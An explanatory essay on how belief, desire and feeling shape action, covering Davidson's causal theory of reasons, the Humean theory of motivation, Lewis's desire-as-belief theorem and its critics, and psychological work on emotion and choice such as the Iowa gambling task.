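# How belief shapes action: felt reasons, motivated reasoning and the limits of choosing what to believe

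## What does it mean to act on a belief?

People usually explain what someone does by what that person believes and wants. For example, Sydney walked to the fridge because she wanted a beer and thought there was one in it. *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025), which gives this example, treats belief and desire as the basic elements of folk psychology, the everyday understanding of why people act as they do. Philosophers have long argued over how such explanations work and whether people can choose what to believe. Psychologists and economists have measured how much behaviour changes when beliefs change, and how much people's wishes influence their beliefs.

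### Belief, desire and feeling

Suppose Anna sees a dark sky before leaving for work and picks up her umbrella. If a colleague asks why, she will say that it is going to rain, but that belief alone doesn't explain her action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) uses much the same case to present an objection that goes back to the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. A person who expects rain will take an umbrella only if she also thinks that umbrellas keep water off and does not want to get wet. Someone who enjoys getting wet could expect rain just as Anna does and leave the umbrella at home. Chisholm was objecting to attempts to define each belief by the behaviour that goes with it. These attempts fail because a belief leads to a particular behaviour only in combination with other beliefs and some desire.

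Philosophers use "belief" to mean the state of taking something to be true. A belief need not involve doubt or reflection, and most beliefs are out of mind at any given moment. Anna's belief about the rain is "occurrent" because she is thinking about it as she reaches for the umbrella. Her belief that umbrellas keep water off is "standing" because it guides her even though she may not have thought about it for years.

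Belief also comes in degrees. A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Credence matters to action because people often prepare for things they do not expect. Suppose getting soaked would be ten times as bad for Anna as carrying an umbrella all day. Carrying it is worthwhile whenever her credence in rain is above 0.1, because the badness of a soaking, multiplied by the probability of rain, then exceeds the badness of carrying the umbrella. She can sensibly take it while believing that the day will stay dry. Mandelbaum and Ballarini leave open the dispute over whether belief is simply a high credence or a different kind of state.

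Accepting a claim means treating it as true for some purpose, whether or not one believes it. Anna's brother, who is planning an outdoor wedding, might hire a tent and arrange the seating as though rain were certain, even if he thinks it unlikely. He can adopt that assumption for the wedding plans and drop it when he packs for the honeymoon.

Acting on a belief also involves desire, a state that disposes a person to bring something about and often to feel attracted to it. Desires move people to act, give them urges, and incline them to joy when they get what they want and sorrow when they do not. According to *Desire* (Schroeder, 2006), philosophers disagree about whether a state is a desire because it tends to produce action, because it is tied to pleasure, or because it opens a person to learning from reward. The action-based theory has the most adherents, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia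 of Philosophy's discussion of desire. On that theory, for Nora to want tea is for her to be disposed to get some, and any warm feeling she has about tea is a side effect.

Affect is pleasant or unpleasant feeling, including moods and the feeling part of emotions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes affect from sensation, since the same touch on the arm can bring great pleasure or great distress, depending on mood, history and who is touching. When Anna reaches for the umbrella, she may shudder at the memory of last week's wet shoes, or she may feel nothing in particular.

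Anna has probably not deliberated, either. Deliberation is reflection on what to do, and Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, call it practical both because it is about action and because it moves people to act. Anna would be deliberating if she stood at the door weighing the umbrella's bulk against the chance of rain, but on most mornings she just takes it.

### Two kinds of reason

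The word "reason" covers at least two things, which can differ in a given case. A normative reason is a consideration that really counts in favour of an act or a belief. A motivating reason is the consideration in light of which a person acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it and may also be the minister's motivating reason. But a corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Her motivating reason is then not a normative reason for a minister to act, although the reduction in obesity still counts in favour of the tax.

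A person can even act on something false. Othello kills Desdemona because, as he sees it, she has been unfaithful. She has not, so her supposed infidelity cannot count in favour of anything. The consideration that moves him (her infidelity) is therefore different from the fact that explains the killing (that he believes she was unfaithful).

Most philosophers now take motivating reasons to be the considerations themselves, the things a person believes, though for much of the twentieth century philosophers took them to be mental states. Othello broods on what he thinks Desdemona has done, and Anna thinks about the weather; neither is thinking about their own mind. Occasionally the consideration is a fact about the person's own mind, as when a man goes to his doctor because he is convinced that the security services are after him and sees that this conviction is a bad sign. Usually, though,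 people don't think about the mental states that enable them to act on a consideration.

### Davidson's account

The most influential account of acting for a reason comes from the American philosopher Donald Davidson, in his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", which opens his book *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Davidson used "reason" in its older sense, for states of mind. He argued that someone who acts for a reason always has a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. He called this pair of states the primary reason. Pro attitudes include desires in the ordinary sense, but also urges, moral principles, tastes, a sense of duty and passing whims. A person can have a pro attitude towards an action without thinking it worthwhile. A man might have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint and never think it a good idea, even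 as he gives in to it.

The belief and desire together "rationalise" the action, in Davidson's term, by showing what the agent saw in it. They do so only under some descriptions of the action. Davidson imagines coming home and flipping a switch, which turns on the light and also, without his knowing it, alerts a prowler. These are all descriptions of a single action. His wanting the light on rationalises that action as turning on the light but not as alerting a prowler, which is why he turned on the light intentionally but didn't intentionally alert the prowler.

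A belief and a want can make sense of an action, but Davidson also claims that together they cause it. Many philosophers of the time, influenced by Wittgenstein, denied this. They thought that giving a reason explains an action by redescribing it and fitting it into a familiar pattern. On their view, when we learn that a driver raised his arm in order to signal, we come to see the movement as signalling, and the explanation doesn't need to involve a cause.

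Davidson replied that a person can have a reason for an action and perform the action, yet not do it because of that reason. The driver knows that he ought to signal and that raising his arm would do it, but when he raises his arm he may be waving to a friend. Similarly, someone who poisons Charles, who is in pain, may want both to spare him suffering and to get him out of the way. Each desire, together with the belief that the poison will kill, makes the act intelligible. If the poisoner acted on only one desire, we cannot identify it by how well it fits the act, because both fit. Davidson concluded that the poisoner acted on the desire that caused the act.

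Speaks (2004) observes in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* that this argument rests on the lack of a good alternative, and Davidson more or less admitted this. A philosopher could answer it by explaining the "because" without causes. Still, the burden is rightly on those who deny that reasons are causes, since talk of patterns and contexts does not by itself distinguish the two poisoners. The view that reasons are causes has since become "possibly the most widespread and accepted theory of intentional action", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

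One objection Davidson answered was that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, whereas wanting to turn on a light and turning it on seem to be linked by meaning. He replied that describing an event by its cause does not make them the same event. When we call an injury a burn, for example, we mention what caused it, but the fire and the injury remain separate events. A desire also shows itself in feelings and in other actions, so its meaning does not reduce to the one act it explains.

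The other objection was that causes imply laws, and there seem to be no laws of the form "whoever has this reason does that". Davidson agreed that there are none, and thought that no refinement would produce any, because what looks afterwards like *the* reason was only one of many considerations at the time. But he thought reasons could still be causes, since anyone who sees a rock break a window knows what broke it without knowing a law that predicts which blows break which windows. If he was right, research on belief and action can find tendencies of varying strength, but nobody should expect it to yield exact rules.

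There is good evidence that beliefs have effects. Mandelbaum and Ballarini describe an experiment in which researchers gave smokers cigarettes with or without nicotine, and told half of each group the truth about what they were smoking and the other half a falsehood. Believing that the cigarette contained nicotine had more effect on cravings, and on a form of learning from reward, than the nicotine did. Porot and Mandelbaum (2022), in *The Science of Belief*, add that the belief changed activity in the ventral striatum, a brain region involved in such learning. They reasonably take results like this to show that belief is a real cause, not just a convenient way of talking. But a smoker whose craving fades has not acted on her belief. The belief has affected her in some other way, and that possibility is the main problem for Davidson's theory.

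### The climber

In a 1973 paper, Davidson raised a problem with his own 1963 account of action. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. This want and belief unnerve him so much that his grip loosens. The case fits the 1963 account, because a pro attitude and a matching belief cause a movement. Yet the climber may never have chosen to let go, and he did not do it intentionally.

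Philosophers call such cases deviant causal chains. Pacherie (2002), in *The Role of Emotions in the Explanation of Action*, pairs the climber example with a gentler one from the philosopher Lawrence Davis, in which a suitor intends to kneel and propose, but the thought overwhelms him and he sinks down because his knees give way. The deviation can also occur outside the body. Davidson borrows from Daniel Bennett the case of a man who shoots at his victim and misses by a wide margin, but stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim to death.

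What the cases establish is limited. The causal claim can still be a necessary condition, and Speaks points out that the 1963 paper offered it as no more than that. In his formulation, a person does something intentionally only if there is some feature such that

- she has a pro attitude towards actions with that feature,
- she believes that what she is doing has it, and
- this attitude and this belief cause her to do it.

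A full definition would have to add to the list that the belief and the want cause the action "in the right way", and then explain what the right way is. Davidson despaired of explaining it. Requiring the belief and the want to first produce a further want, to loosen the grip, does not help, because that want might unnerve the climber too. Later philosophers have proposed that in a real action the agent keeps guiding the movement as it unfolds, and that the action's consequences must come about roughly as planned. The first proposal deals well with the climber and the suitor, neither of whom is guiding anything, and the second deals well with the pigs. How to define guidance remains an open question. *Is motor representation a potential answer to the problem of causal deviance?* (Chen, 2025) examines whether the answer lies in motor representations, the states by which the mind specifies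 bodily movements.

### Felt reasons

For both the climber and the suitor, the link that goes wrong is a feeling. The climber's belief makes him nervous, and his nerves move his hand, but they give him no reason to let go. Feelings can also play a different role. In a 2008 entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Max and Caroline are deciding whether to have dinner at a restaurant called the Alcove. She mentions its onion rings, which are the size of doughnuts, and he mentions how hard it is to park there. Her remark produces a tug towards going and his produces a tug away from it, and each tug attaches to a fact about the restaurant.

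"Felt reason", a working label rather than an established term, means a consideration that a person experiences, through attraction, aversion or emotion, as favouring an act. A felt reason can be a bad one, as Othello's jealousy shows, and the definition leaves open whether every motivating reason is felt. It excludes influences that merely prompt an act. In Sandis's example, the smell of a bakery moves someone to go in and buy a loaf, but the smell is not his reason for buying it. If the climber had felt the danger as a reason to let go, and had let go for that reason, he would have acted on a felt reason, and his partner would have had a much more serious complaint against him.

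### Four questions about belief and action

There are four open questions about how belief shapes action. The first is whether belief needs feeling in order to move people. David Hume held that reason alone never moves anyone, and Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, argues that the standard belief-desire model misses the part that pleasure and displeasure play in nearly all decisions. The second is how often action comes from belief at all. Pacherie gives the example of a drilled soldier who clicks his heels on command even though he wants to start a mutiny. The third is whether people can choose what they believe, either directly, by deciding to, or only indirectly, through steps such as seeking evidence. The fourth is whether wishes shape beliefs. In Davidson's account, a want and a belief make separate contributions to an action. If wanting something to be true helps make a person believe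 it, the want contributes both directly and through the belief.

Much of the evidence on these questions consists of two kinds of statistic. A correlation, *r*, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. Its square is the share of the variation in one that goes with variation in the other, so an *r* of 0.3 corresponds to 9 per cent. A standardised difference, *d*, is the gap between the averages of two groups divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of scores within a group. If *d* is 0.5 and scores follow a bell curve, the average member of the higher group scores above about 69 per cent of the lower group.

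## Can a belief move someone to act without a desire or a feeling?

A man gets up at four in the morning to drive his neighbour to the airport. He doesn't want to go, but he promised, and he believes that people should keep their promises. Davidson would say that the man has a pro attitude towards keeping promises as well as a belief that this drive will keep one. One could reply that his belief that people should keep their promises was enough on its own to get him out of bed.

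The Humean theory of motivation, named after the Scottish philosopher David Hume, rejects that reply. In its full form, the theory holds that nobody acts without a desire, and that reasoning cannot give a person a new desire unless it starts from one they already have. Sinhababu (2008) defends both claims in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*. The two claims need separate treatment because a philosopher can accept that the man wants to keep his promise and still think he wants to only because he believes he should.

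### Hume's argument

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that people use reason only to work out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and to discover facts, above all about causes and effects. He argued that neither alone moves anyone to act. A merchant adds up his accounts with a customer because he wants to know what will settle the debt, and if he had no interest in the debt, the total would not move him to do anything. Learning that coffee keeps people awake affects what someone does only if they want to stay awake or to sleep.

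Hume also argued that passions represent nothing. A belief can be true or false because it represents the world as being a certain way, but Hume thought that a man's anger no more represents anything than his height does. Reasoning can therefore count against a passion only by correcting a belief it depends on, as when someone who is afraid of a burglar finds that the cat made the noise.

Sums and causal facts don't move people to act by themselves, but an opponent of Hume's arguments will say that beliefs about what is good or right are different, and Hume gives no examples of those here. It is also hard to accept that fear represents nothing, since it seems to present its object as dangerous.

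Hume had an answer to cases like the airport drive. Some passions, such as kindness to children, are calm, and they disturb the mind so little that people mistake their effects for the effects of reason. Lewis (1999) gives a similar answer in *Desire as belief*, which first appeared in 1988. In his example, a philosophy department must choose between two candidates, Meane and Neiss. Neiss is your old friend, fair-minded and easy to work with. Meane is the opposite, but a slightly better philosopher. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that hiring Meane would be good, all things considered. Lewis replies that cold desires, like your desire to hire the best candidate, can move people just as warm ones can, like your desire to have Neiss as a colleague.

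So the Humean theory does not require feeling, which makes it easier to defend but harder to test. If you can have a desire without feeling it, the main evidence that you had it may be that you voted for Meane. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare raise the worry that if anything that gets a person to act counts as a desire, then every action involves one by definition.

### Direction of fit

In 1987 the philosopher Michael Smith tried to give the theory more content, with an argument that starts from an example of Elizabeth Anscombe's. A man goes round a shop with a shopping list, and a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. If the man's shopping doesn't match his list, the mistake is in the shopping, but if it doesn't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. A desire is like the list, because the world has to change to fit it, while a belief is like the record,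 because it has to change to fit the world. Philosophers call this difference the direction of fit.

Smith replaced the image with a difference in how belief and desire behave. Suppose Anna opens the cupboard and sees no umbrella. A belief that it was there will tend to disappear, while a desire for it to be there will tend to persist and lead her to look for it.

Smith argues for the first part of the Humean theory as follows. Anyone who has a motivating reason has a goal, and to have a goal is to be in a state that the world has to fit. Only desires are states of that kind, so every motivating reason includes a desire. Smith uses "desire" very broadly, to include hopes and wishes, and accepts Davidson's term "pro attitude" for it.

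In *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation*, Pettit (1987) replied that Smith had not identified the central issue, let alone settled it in the Humeans' favour. That seems right, because Smith's argument shows that a desire is present whenever someone acts, but not where the desire came from.

### Desires that come from beliefs

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel distinguished desires by their origins. Some, such as hunger, come over people. Others are what he called motivated desires, which people have for reasons. Suppose Nora learns that she will be moving to Italy next year and signs up for Italian lessons. She now wants to learn Italian. A Humean will trace this to a standing desire for her own future welfare. Nagel thought that recognizing she will have a reason to speak Italian next year can be enough to move her now. If it does, it follows that she wants to learn,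 but this desire is a consequence of her motivation and contributes nothing to it.

John McDowell gave a similar account of virtue. A kind person who notices that a guest is shy and miserable sees a reason to go over and talk. We can say that she wanted to put the guest at ease, but this only records that her view of the situation moved her. McDowell held that someone who felt no such pull would not see the situation in quite the same way. Smith (1989) counts him among the philosophers who think that a cognitive state can motivate on its own.

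Jonathan Dancy went further, arguing that a person is moved by a pair of beliefs, one about how things are and one about how they would be if she acted. He took desire to be the state of being motivated by those beliefs.

A single state might instead both represent and motivate. J. E. J. Altham called such a state a "besire". The kind guest's view that she ought to go over would be a besire if it were both a belief and a desire. A besire can have two contents, so that the guest's state has to fit the facts about what she ought to do, while what she does has to fit the state. This answers the obvious objection that no state can both disappear and persist when its owner perceives that its content is false. Smith's better objection is that people can keep the belief and lose the motivation, as those who are exhausted or depressed often seem to do. This suggests that the belief and the motivation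 were separate states from the start.

Sinhababu denies that reasoning from belief alone ever produces a desire. In a test case from Stephen Darwall, Roberta, who has had a sheltered upbringing, sees a film about the hardships of textile workers and decides to help with a boycott. Darwall thinks that learning the facts gave her a new desire, without drawing on any she already had. Sinhababu would say that Roberta already wanted people not to suffer. On his view, this desire had little effect until the film presented suffering vividly, and her dismay as she watched is a sign that she already had it.

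Roberta's behaviour fits both explanations. The Humean one has the advantage of using only what we already need to explain why the smell of bread makes a hungry person hungrier. Its weakness is that Humeans can always suppose an earlier desire, however little evidence there is for one.

### Lewis's theorem

Lewis tried to settle part of this dispute with mathematics. He took his opponent to hold that a rational person desires something exactly as much as she believes it to be good. He also argued against besires, states that are both belief and desire. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, quote him as treating such states and "desires necessarily connected to beliefs" as two descriptions of the same thing.

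Let A be the claim that the department hires Meane, and let Å (pronounced "A-halo") be the claim that it would be good if the department did. C(A) is your credence in A, and V(A) is how much you desire A, on a scale from 0 to 1. The desire-as-belief thesis is that V(A) = C(Å) for every claim A and every rational person.

Lewis added the assumption, now known as Invariance, that learning A leaves V(A) unchanged. How good it would be to hire Meane should not depend on whether the department hires Meane. If you learn A, your credence in Å becomes C(Å given A), and by the thesis that is how much you now desire A. By Invariance you desire A as much as before, which was C(Å). So C(Å given A) = C(Å), which means that A and Å must be independent, and they must stay independent whatever a rational person learns.

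They do not. Suppose that C(A) and C(Å) are both 0.5 and that A and Å are independent, so each of the four possible combinations has a credence of 0.25. A reliable colleague then tells you that Meane will get the job, or that it would be good if Meane did, or both. This rules out the combination in which both are false, and your credence in each of the other three rises to one third.

| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after |
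|---|---|---|
| Meane gets the job, and that is good | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Meane gets the job, and that is not good | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Meane does not get it, but it would have been good | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Meane does not get it, and it would not have been good | 0.25 | 0 |

C(Å) is the sum of the first and third rows, so it has risen from 0.5 to 0.67. C(Å given A) is the first row's share of the first two rows, which is still 0.5. The thesis and Invariance together require these numbers to be equal. Lewis concluded that we should give up the desire-as-belief thesis, since otherwise we would have to give up the standard rule for learning from evidence. Hájek and Pettit note that weakening the thesis to make desire only roughly equal or proportional to belief does not help, because the gap between the two numbers can be large.

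### Replies to the theorem

Huw Price replied in 1989 that the thesis should have used a conditional credence, so that V(A) = C(Å given A). On this version, you desire A to the degree that you expect it to be good if it happens. In the example, this value is 0.5 both before and after the colleague speaks, so the problem disappears.

Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, reconstructs Lewis's answer. Lewis argued that Price's equation amounts to V(A) = C(G given A), where G is the claim that something objectively good happens. He had no proof against this view, but he thought it the wrong kind of anti-Humeanism because it implies that all rational people have desires directed at the same ultimate good. He wanted to refute a kind that allows rational people with the same information to value different things. Campbell replies that G could be a different claim for each person,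 with each person judging outcomes by their own standard. This is a fair reply, but the more freely G varies between people, the more it seems to reflect what each person already desires.

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, offers a different equation, in which a rational person desires something in proportion to its expected goodness. If hiring Meane has an even chance of being worth 10 and an even chance of being worth 2, you should desire it to degree 6. Broome shows that this is consistent with decision theory and argues that Humeans and their opponents should both accept it, which would mean that the equation can't be used to settle their dispute.

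A further problem is that Invariance conflicts with the decision theory that Lewis was using, as Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, point out. In that theory, which comes from Richard Jeffrey, V(A) measures how welcome the news that A is true would be. A person who is almost certain to survive the day would not be excited to hear that she will. Formally, let T be a claim that is bound to be true, so that its value never changes. Then

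V(T) = V(A)C(A) + V(not-A)C(not-A).

As C(A) approaches 1, the second term approaches 0, so V(A) must approach V(T). Learning A therefore changes V(A), except in special cases.

Bradley and Stefánsson nevertheless reject the simple desire-as-belief thesis, using an argument that does not rely on a theorem. Suppose two friends, Ann and Bob, fall off your boat and are about to drown. You are almost certain that it would be good to save Ann, so the thesis implies that your desire to save her is close to 1. Saving both would be about twice as desirable as saving one, so your credence that it would be good to save both would have to be close to 2, but no credence can exceed 1. With six friends in the water, your credence that it would be good to save any one of them could be no higher than one in six. This shows that an acceptable version of the thesis must allow for degrees of goodness, as Broome's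 does.

Hájek and Pettit keep the original equation but change what Å stands for. Lewis assumed that Å is the same claim for everybody. But on some theories of ethics, "hiring Meane would be good" means something like "I approve of hiring Meane", so what it expresses depends on the speaker's state of mind. When the colleague's information changes your state of mind, it may also change which claim Å stands for, and the new claim need not have a credence of 0.67. Lewis had anticipated this reply and called it too easy a victory, because we would no longer have to read Å as a claim about what is objectively good. The reply also makes disagreement puzzling, since if I report my approval and you report your disapproval, we have not contradicted each other. Hájek and Pettit answer that people who assume their minds work alike can treat such a difference as a sign that one of them has gone wrong.

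In *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory*, Byrne and Hájek (1997) suggested that causal decision theory might offer another way to avoid Lewis's argument. This theory values acts by what they cause rather than by what they are evidence for. But in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, Williams (2010) argues that versions of Lewis's argument also apply to causal decision theory.

The theorem matters less to whether belief alone can move someone to act than the literature might suggest. At most it rules out the desire-as-belief thesis and the looser versions on which desire roughly matches belief or is proportional to it. The views of Nagel, McDowell and Dancy don't depend on any of these. Even if the thesis were true, it would not refute the Humean theory. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that the thesis concerns how a rational person's desires should match her beliefs. Smith accepts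 that rationality may require people with certain beliefs to have certain desires, but he still treats the beliefs and desires as separate states.

### What feeling adds

Even if cold desires can move people, a case of Warren Quinn's suggests that something is missing without feeling. Quinn imagines being in a state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees. He does not want to hear music or news, and he gets nothing out of turning the radios on. By Smith's test he has a desire, since the state moves him to turn the radio on and persists until it is on. But nothing seems to him to count in favour of turning it on, so he has no felt reason to do it.

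Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, agree with Quinn that this man has no reason to turn on radios. A reason, in their sense, makes an act rational given what the person has to go on. Someone with good grounds to think her glass contains gin has such a reason to drink it, even if it contains petrol. They argue that a person has such a reason only if she could rationally conclude, on reflection, that she has it. Quinn's man can discover his disposition only by watching what he does, as a stranger might, and even then he finds nothing to recommend turning on radios.

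Smithies and Weiss argue that a feeling of attraction is different. If the man felt drawn to turning on radios for its own sake, he could notice the feeling by introspection and see that it counted in favour of turning them on. The feeling need not be present when he acts. Someone who has always hated tomatoes can pass over them at a salad bar while deep in conversation, because she would feel disgust if she thought about eating one. Smithies and Weiss conclude that our most basic desires are feelings of attraction and aversion, or dispositions to have them, and that other desires derive from these. For example, a person who wants to swallow cod liver oil may feel no attraction to it, only an aversion to the joint pain she thinks it will relieve.

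The weak step in the argument is the inference that someone who notices an attraction to an act has a reason to do it. Dancy rejects this inference, arguing that wanting to do something silly doesn't make it any less silly. Smithies and Weiss discuss Davidson's example of a man with a yen to drink a can of paint. They say his yen does give him a reason to drink it, but the prospect of being sick far outweighs that reason. Their view is consistent, but reflection alone will not persuade someone who starts out agreeing with Dancy.

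They claim that if a creature had no feelings at all, its desires would give it no reason to act. Such a creature could still have states that moved it exactly as our feelings move us, they say, so they do not claim that feeling is necessary for motivation.

Döring (2007), in *Seeing What to Do*, gives feeling a larger role. She thinks the usual theories face a dilemma. A Humean desire can explain why someone acts, but if it is just a disposition, like the one in Quinn's case, it does not justify the act. A judgement that an act is right could justify it, but it is unclear how a judgement could move anyone. Döring's solution is that emotions both justify and motivate, because they are "affective perceptions". Suppose a woman sees a parent harshly punishing a toddler for dropping an ice cream. In her indignation, she sees the punishment as unjust. If she accepts what she sees, she judges that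 it is unjust, and the same indignation moves her to step in.

On this view, the feeling is part of how a person sees the object of their emotion. Two people at a zoo may agree that a gorilla is dangerous, though one is calm and the other is terrified. If they notice the cage door is open, the calm one will probably start to see the danger as the other does, though both might still describe it in the same words.

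In his theory of "felt evaluations", Bennett Helm also treats feeling as a way of registering value, but he puts more emphasis on how feelings fit together. To fear for a vase as it wobbles is to feel the danger to something that matters to you. If you fear for it, you should feel relief when it settles and sadness if it breaks. For Helm, a thing matters to someone when their feelings about it form such a pattern, and their judgements about its value should fit the pattern too.

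Humeans can reply that none of this requires a new source of motivation. In *Emotions as Modulators of Desire*, Yip argues that emotions move people mainly by changing the strength of their desires. He starts from cases that Rosalind Hursthouse raised against the Humean theory. In one, Jane is so angry with Joan that she tears at Joan's photograph and gouges out the eyes, though not as a means to anything. Smith's answer was that she simply wants to tear the photograph. Yip accepts this, but thinks Humeans need to explain why anger would produce such a desire.

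He also considers Andrea Scarantino's case of a tiger that escapes at a circus. Two men want to avoid being eaten, and both remember from a documentary that they should move slowly and not look the tiger in the eye. One, whose military training has left him unable to feel fear, walks calmly to the exit. The other stares at the tiger and runs. If the same beliefs and desires can lead to such different actions, fear seems to motivate action on its own. Yip replies that the men's desires differ, because fear does more than make the second man want safety. It also directly strengthens particular desires, such as the desire to run, and weakens others, such as a desire to look brave. The second man then acts on the strongest of these, as the Humean theory implies.

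### Fear of something harmless

The theories differ most when a feeling conflicts with a belief. Döring borrows Catherine Elgin's example of Fiona, who is afraid of frogs. Fiona has studied frogs carefully and is convinced that they are harmless, but she still sees them as dangerous. Because this may sound like a phobia, Döring adds an example from Hume. A man hanging from a high tower in an iron cage knows that the iron will hold, but he still trembles when he looks down.

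Döring thinks that Fiona is not contradicting herself, as she would be if fear were partly a belief that its object is dangerous. Döring compares Fiona's fear to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which one of two equal lines looks longer. It makes sense to say "I know the lines are equal, but I see one as longer", whereas it would be absurd to say "but I believe one is longer". Fiona's fear can likewise conflict with what she knows without contradicting it. On Döring's account, an emotion makes an act rational only if the person accepts the way it presents things. Fiona does not accept that frogs are dangerous, so her fear explains why she runs from one but does not justify running.

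Helm objects that the comparison understates the conflict. A person who knows about the illusion has nothing to correct, whereas Fiona's fear conflicts with her own view of frogs. Döring replies that there is enough conflict in both cases, because two sources of information that the person normally trusts contradict each other. Helm seems to have the stronger argument. Nobody thinks a person is less rational because the lines still look unequal to her, but Fiona might reasonably think that she ought to get over her fear.

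Smithies and Weiss seem committed to saying that Fiona's fear gives her some reason to avoid frogs, provided that the fear does not rest on a belief about them. This would be a weak reason that her knowledge could defeat. Being frightened is also unpleasant, which is a simpler reason to stay away from the pond. It is a good reason, and it does not depend on frogs seeming dangerous.

Yip's theory best explains why she runs from frogs. Fear acts on her desire to get away directly, not through her beliefs about frogs, so correcting those beliefs need not weaken the desire. But this explanation leaves open whether she has any reason to run.

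### Judging an act good and feeling no pull towards it

Suppose Ruth, who is depressed, believes it would be good to visit her father in hospital. She believed the same last year and went every week. Now she stays in bed and feels no inclination to go.

This is the hardest case for besires, since Ruth seems to have kept the belief half of the state and lost the desire half. McDowell could say that she no longer sees her father's situation quite as she did. He may be right, but if she describes it in the same words and with the same confidence, the only sign of the change may be that she does not go. McDowell then has much the same problem as Lewis had with cold desires.

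Dancy has a better answer, which is that a belief can motivate someone on its own on one occasion and fail to on another. A match needs oxygen to light, but striking it is what lights it. Likewise, Ruth's good health last year may have enabled her belief to move her without being part of what moved her.

A Humean would naturally conclude that Ruth still has her belief but has lost her desire. Dancy's answer shows that the case does not prove this. But the Humean explanation fits depression well, because depressed people often lose interest in many things at once, including food and company, even where they may have no views about what is right. A general weakening of desire would explain all of these losses together. Smith adds that Ruth is failing by her own standards, since a fully rational person who judged that she should go would have some desire to go.

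Döring defends the view that anyone who judges an act to be right is at least slightly motivated to do it. She must therefore say that Ruth is still slightly motivated, or that Ruth does not really make the judgement. Her theory suggests a more attractive description of the case. Döring imagines someone who works out from a list of features that a person's behaviour must be amusing, but cannot see it as amusing. Similarly, Ruth may work out or remember that a visit would be good without seeing it as good in the way that used to get her to the hospital. On Helm's view, too, Ruth's judgement no longer fits the pattern of feeling that should go with it.

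Smithies and Weiss separate having a reason from acting on it, though they do not discuss depression. They use David Lewis's example of a madman who feels pain as we do but has no motivation to avoid it, and say that he has a reason to avoid pain but fails to act on it. Ruth's case is different because her feelings have gone as well. If she would still feel drawn to her father's bedside on a better day, she may still have the desire and the reason that comes with it. If that disposition has gone too, she can still have a reason to visit because she has good grounds to believe that the visit would be valuable. Either way, she has a reason to go but lacks the feeling that would normally help to move her.

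Yip developed his account for emotions such as fear and anger, but it extends easily to Ruth. If fear can strengthen a desire to run, a low mood could weaken her desire to visit without changing her belief about the visit. She might still go if she has a cold desire to do what she thinks she should, and that desire is stronger than her desire to stay in bed.

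## What do feelings do to people's choices?

A low mood might keep Ruth from visiting her father without changing what she believes about the visit. Psychologists and economists have looked for effects like this in experiments. They disagree about how common these effects are and have proposed several ways feelings might produce them.

### How feelings might guide choice

The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed that people's bodies help them choose. According to his somatic marker hypothesis, a person considering an option has a bodily reaction, or a brain state that stands in for one, that reflects how well the option is likely to turn out. Someone wondering whether to lend money to a cousin might feel her stomach tighten because the last loan went badly. Damasio thought such a reaction could also discourage her from lending even if she didn't notice it.

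The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues suggested that people often consult their feelings about something instead of working out how risky or useful it is. They called this shortcut the affect heuristic. For example, people who like nuclear power tend to rate its benefits high and its risks low, even though these are separate questions. In one experiment, people who read only about its high benefits tended to lower their estimates of its risks.

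Feelings may also override a calculation that someone has already made. The economist George Loewenstein and his colleagues argued this in 2001, calling the idea "risk as feelings". Fear depends much more on how vivid and close a danger seems than on how probable it is, so a traveller who knows that flying is safer than driving may still take the car. The review *Understanding Risky Behavior* credits Loewenstein with distinguishing immediate emotions, which people feel while deciding, from anticipated emotions, which they expect to feel later.

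The psychologist Roy Baumeister thinks that anticipated emotions matter more than current ones. In *How Emotion Shapes Behavior*, Baumeister, Vohs and colleagues (2007) argue that conscious emotions usually develop too slowly to guide what a person is doing at the time. An early human who waited for fear to build up before running from a tiger would have been eaten. In their view, she starts running because of a quick, automatic sense that tigers are bad, which takes perhaps a tenth of a second. The fear comes later and teaches her to avoid the place where she met the tiger.

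They use guilt to show how this feedback works. A man upsets a friend, feels guilty, and thinks about what he should have done. The next time he is in a similar situation, he feels a twinge of guilt and behaves better to avoid feeling guilty again. The Stanford Center on Longevity's summary of their paper highlights an example about regret. Most people who held a lottery ticket refused a small payment to swap it for another with the same chance of winning, apparently because they would regret trading away the winner.

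An anticipated emotion is a belief about how one will feel, not a feeling itself, so it fits easily into Davidson's account of action. For example, a man believes that an unkind remark would leave him feeling guilty, and he wants to avoid that. If Baumeister is right, feelings matter a great deal to what people do, but often through people's beliefs about them.

### The Iowa gambling task

The best-known evidence for somatic markers comes from a card game that Damasio's group developed at the University of Iowa. A player takes cards one at a time from any of four decks, trying to finish with as much play money as possible. Every card pays something, and some also carry a loss. The player does not know that the game ends after 100 cards. *Is deck B a disadvantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* gives the following average results for ten cards from each deck.

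| Deck | Win on every card | Cards in ten with a loss | Total losses | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | 5 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | 1 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | 5 | $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | 1 | $250 | +$250 |

Decks A and B look attractive because they pay twice as much each time, but anyone who keeps choosing them will lose money.

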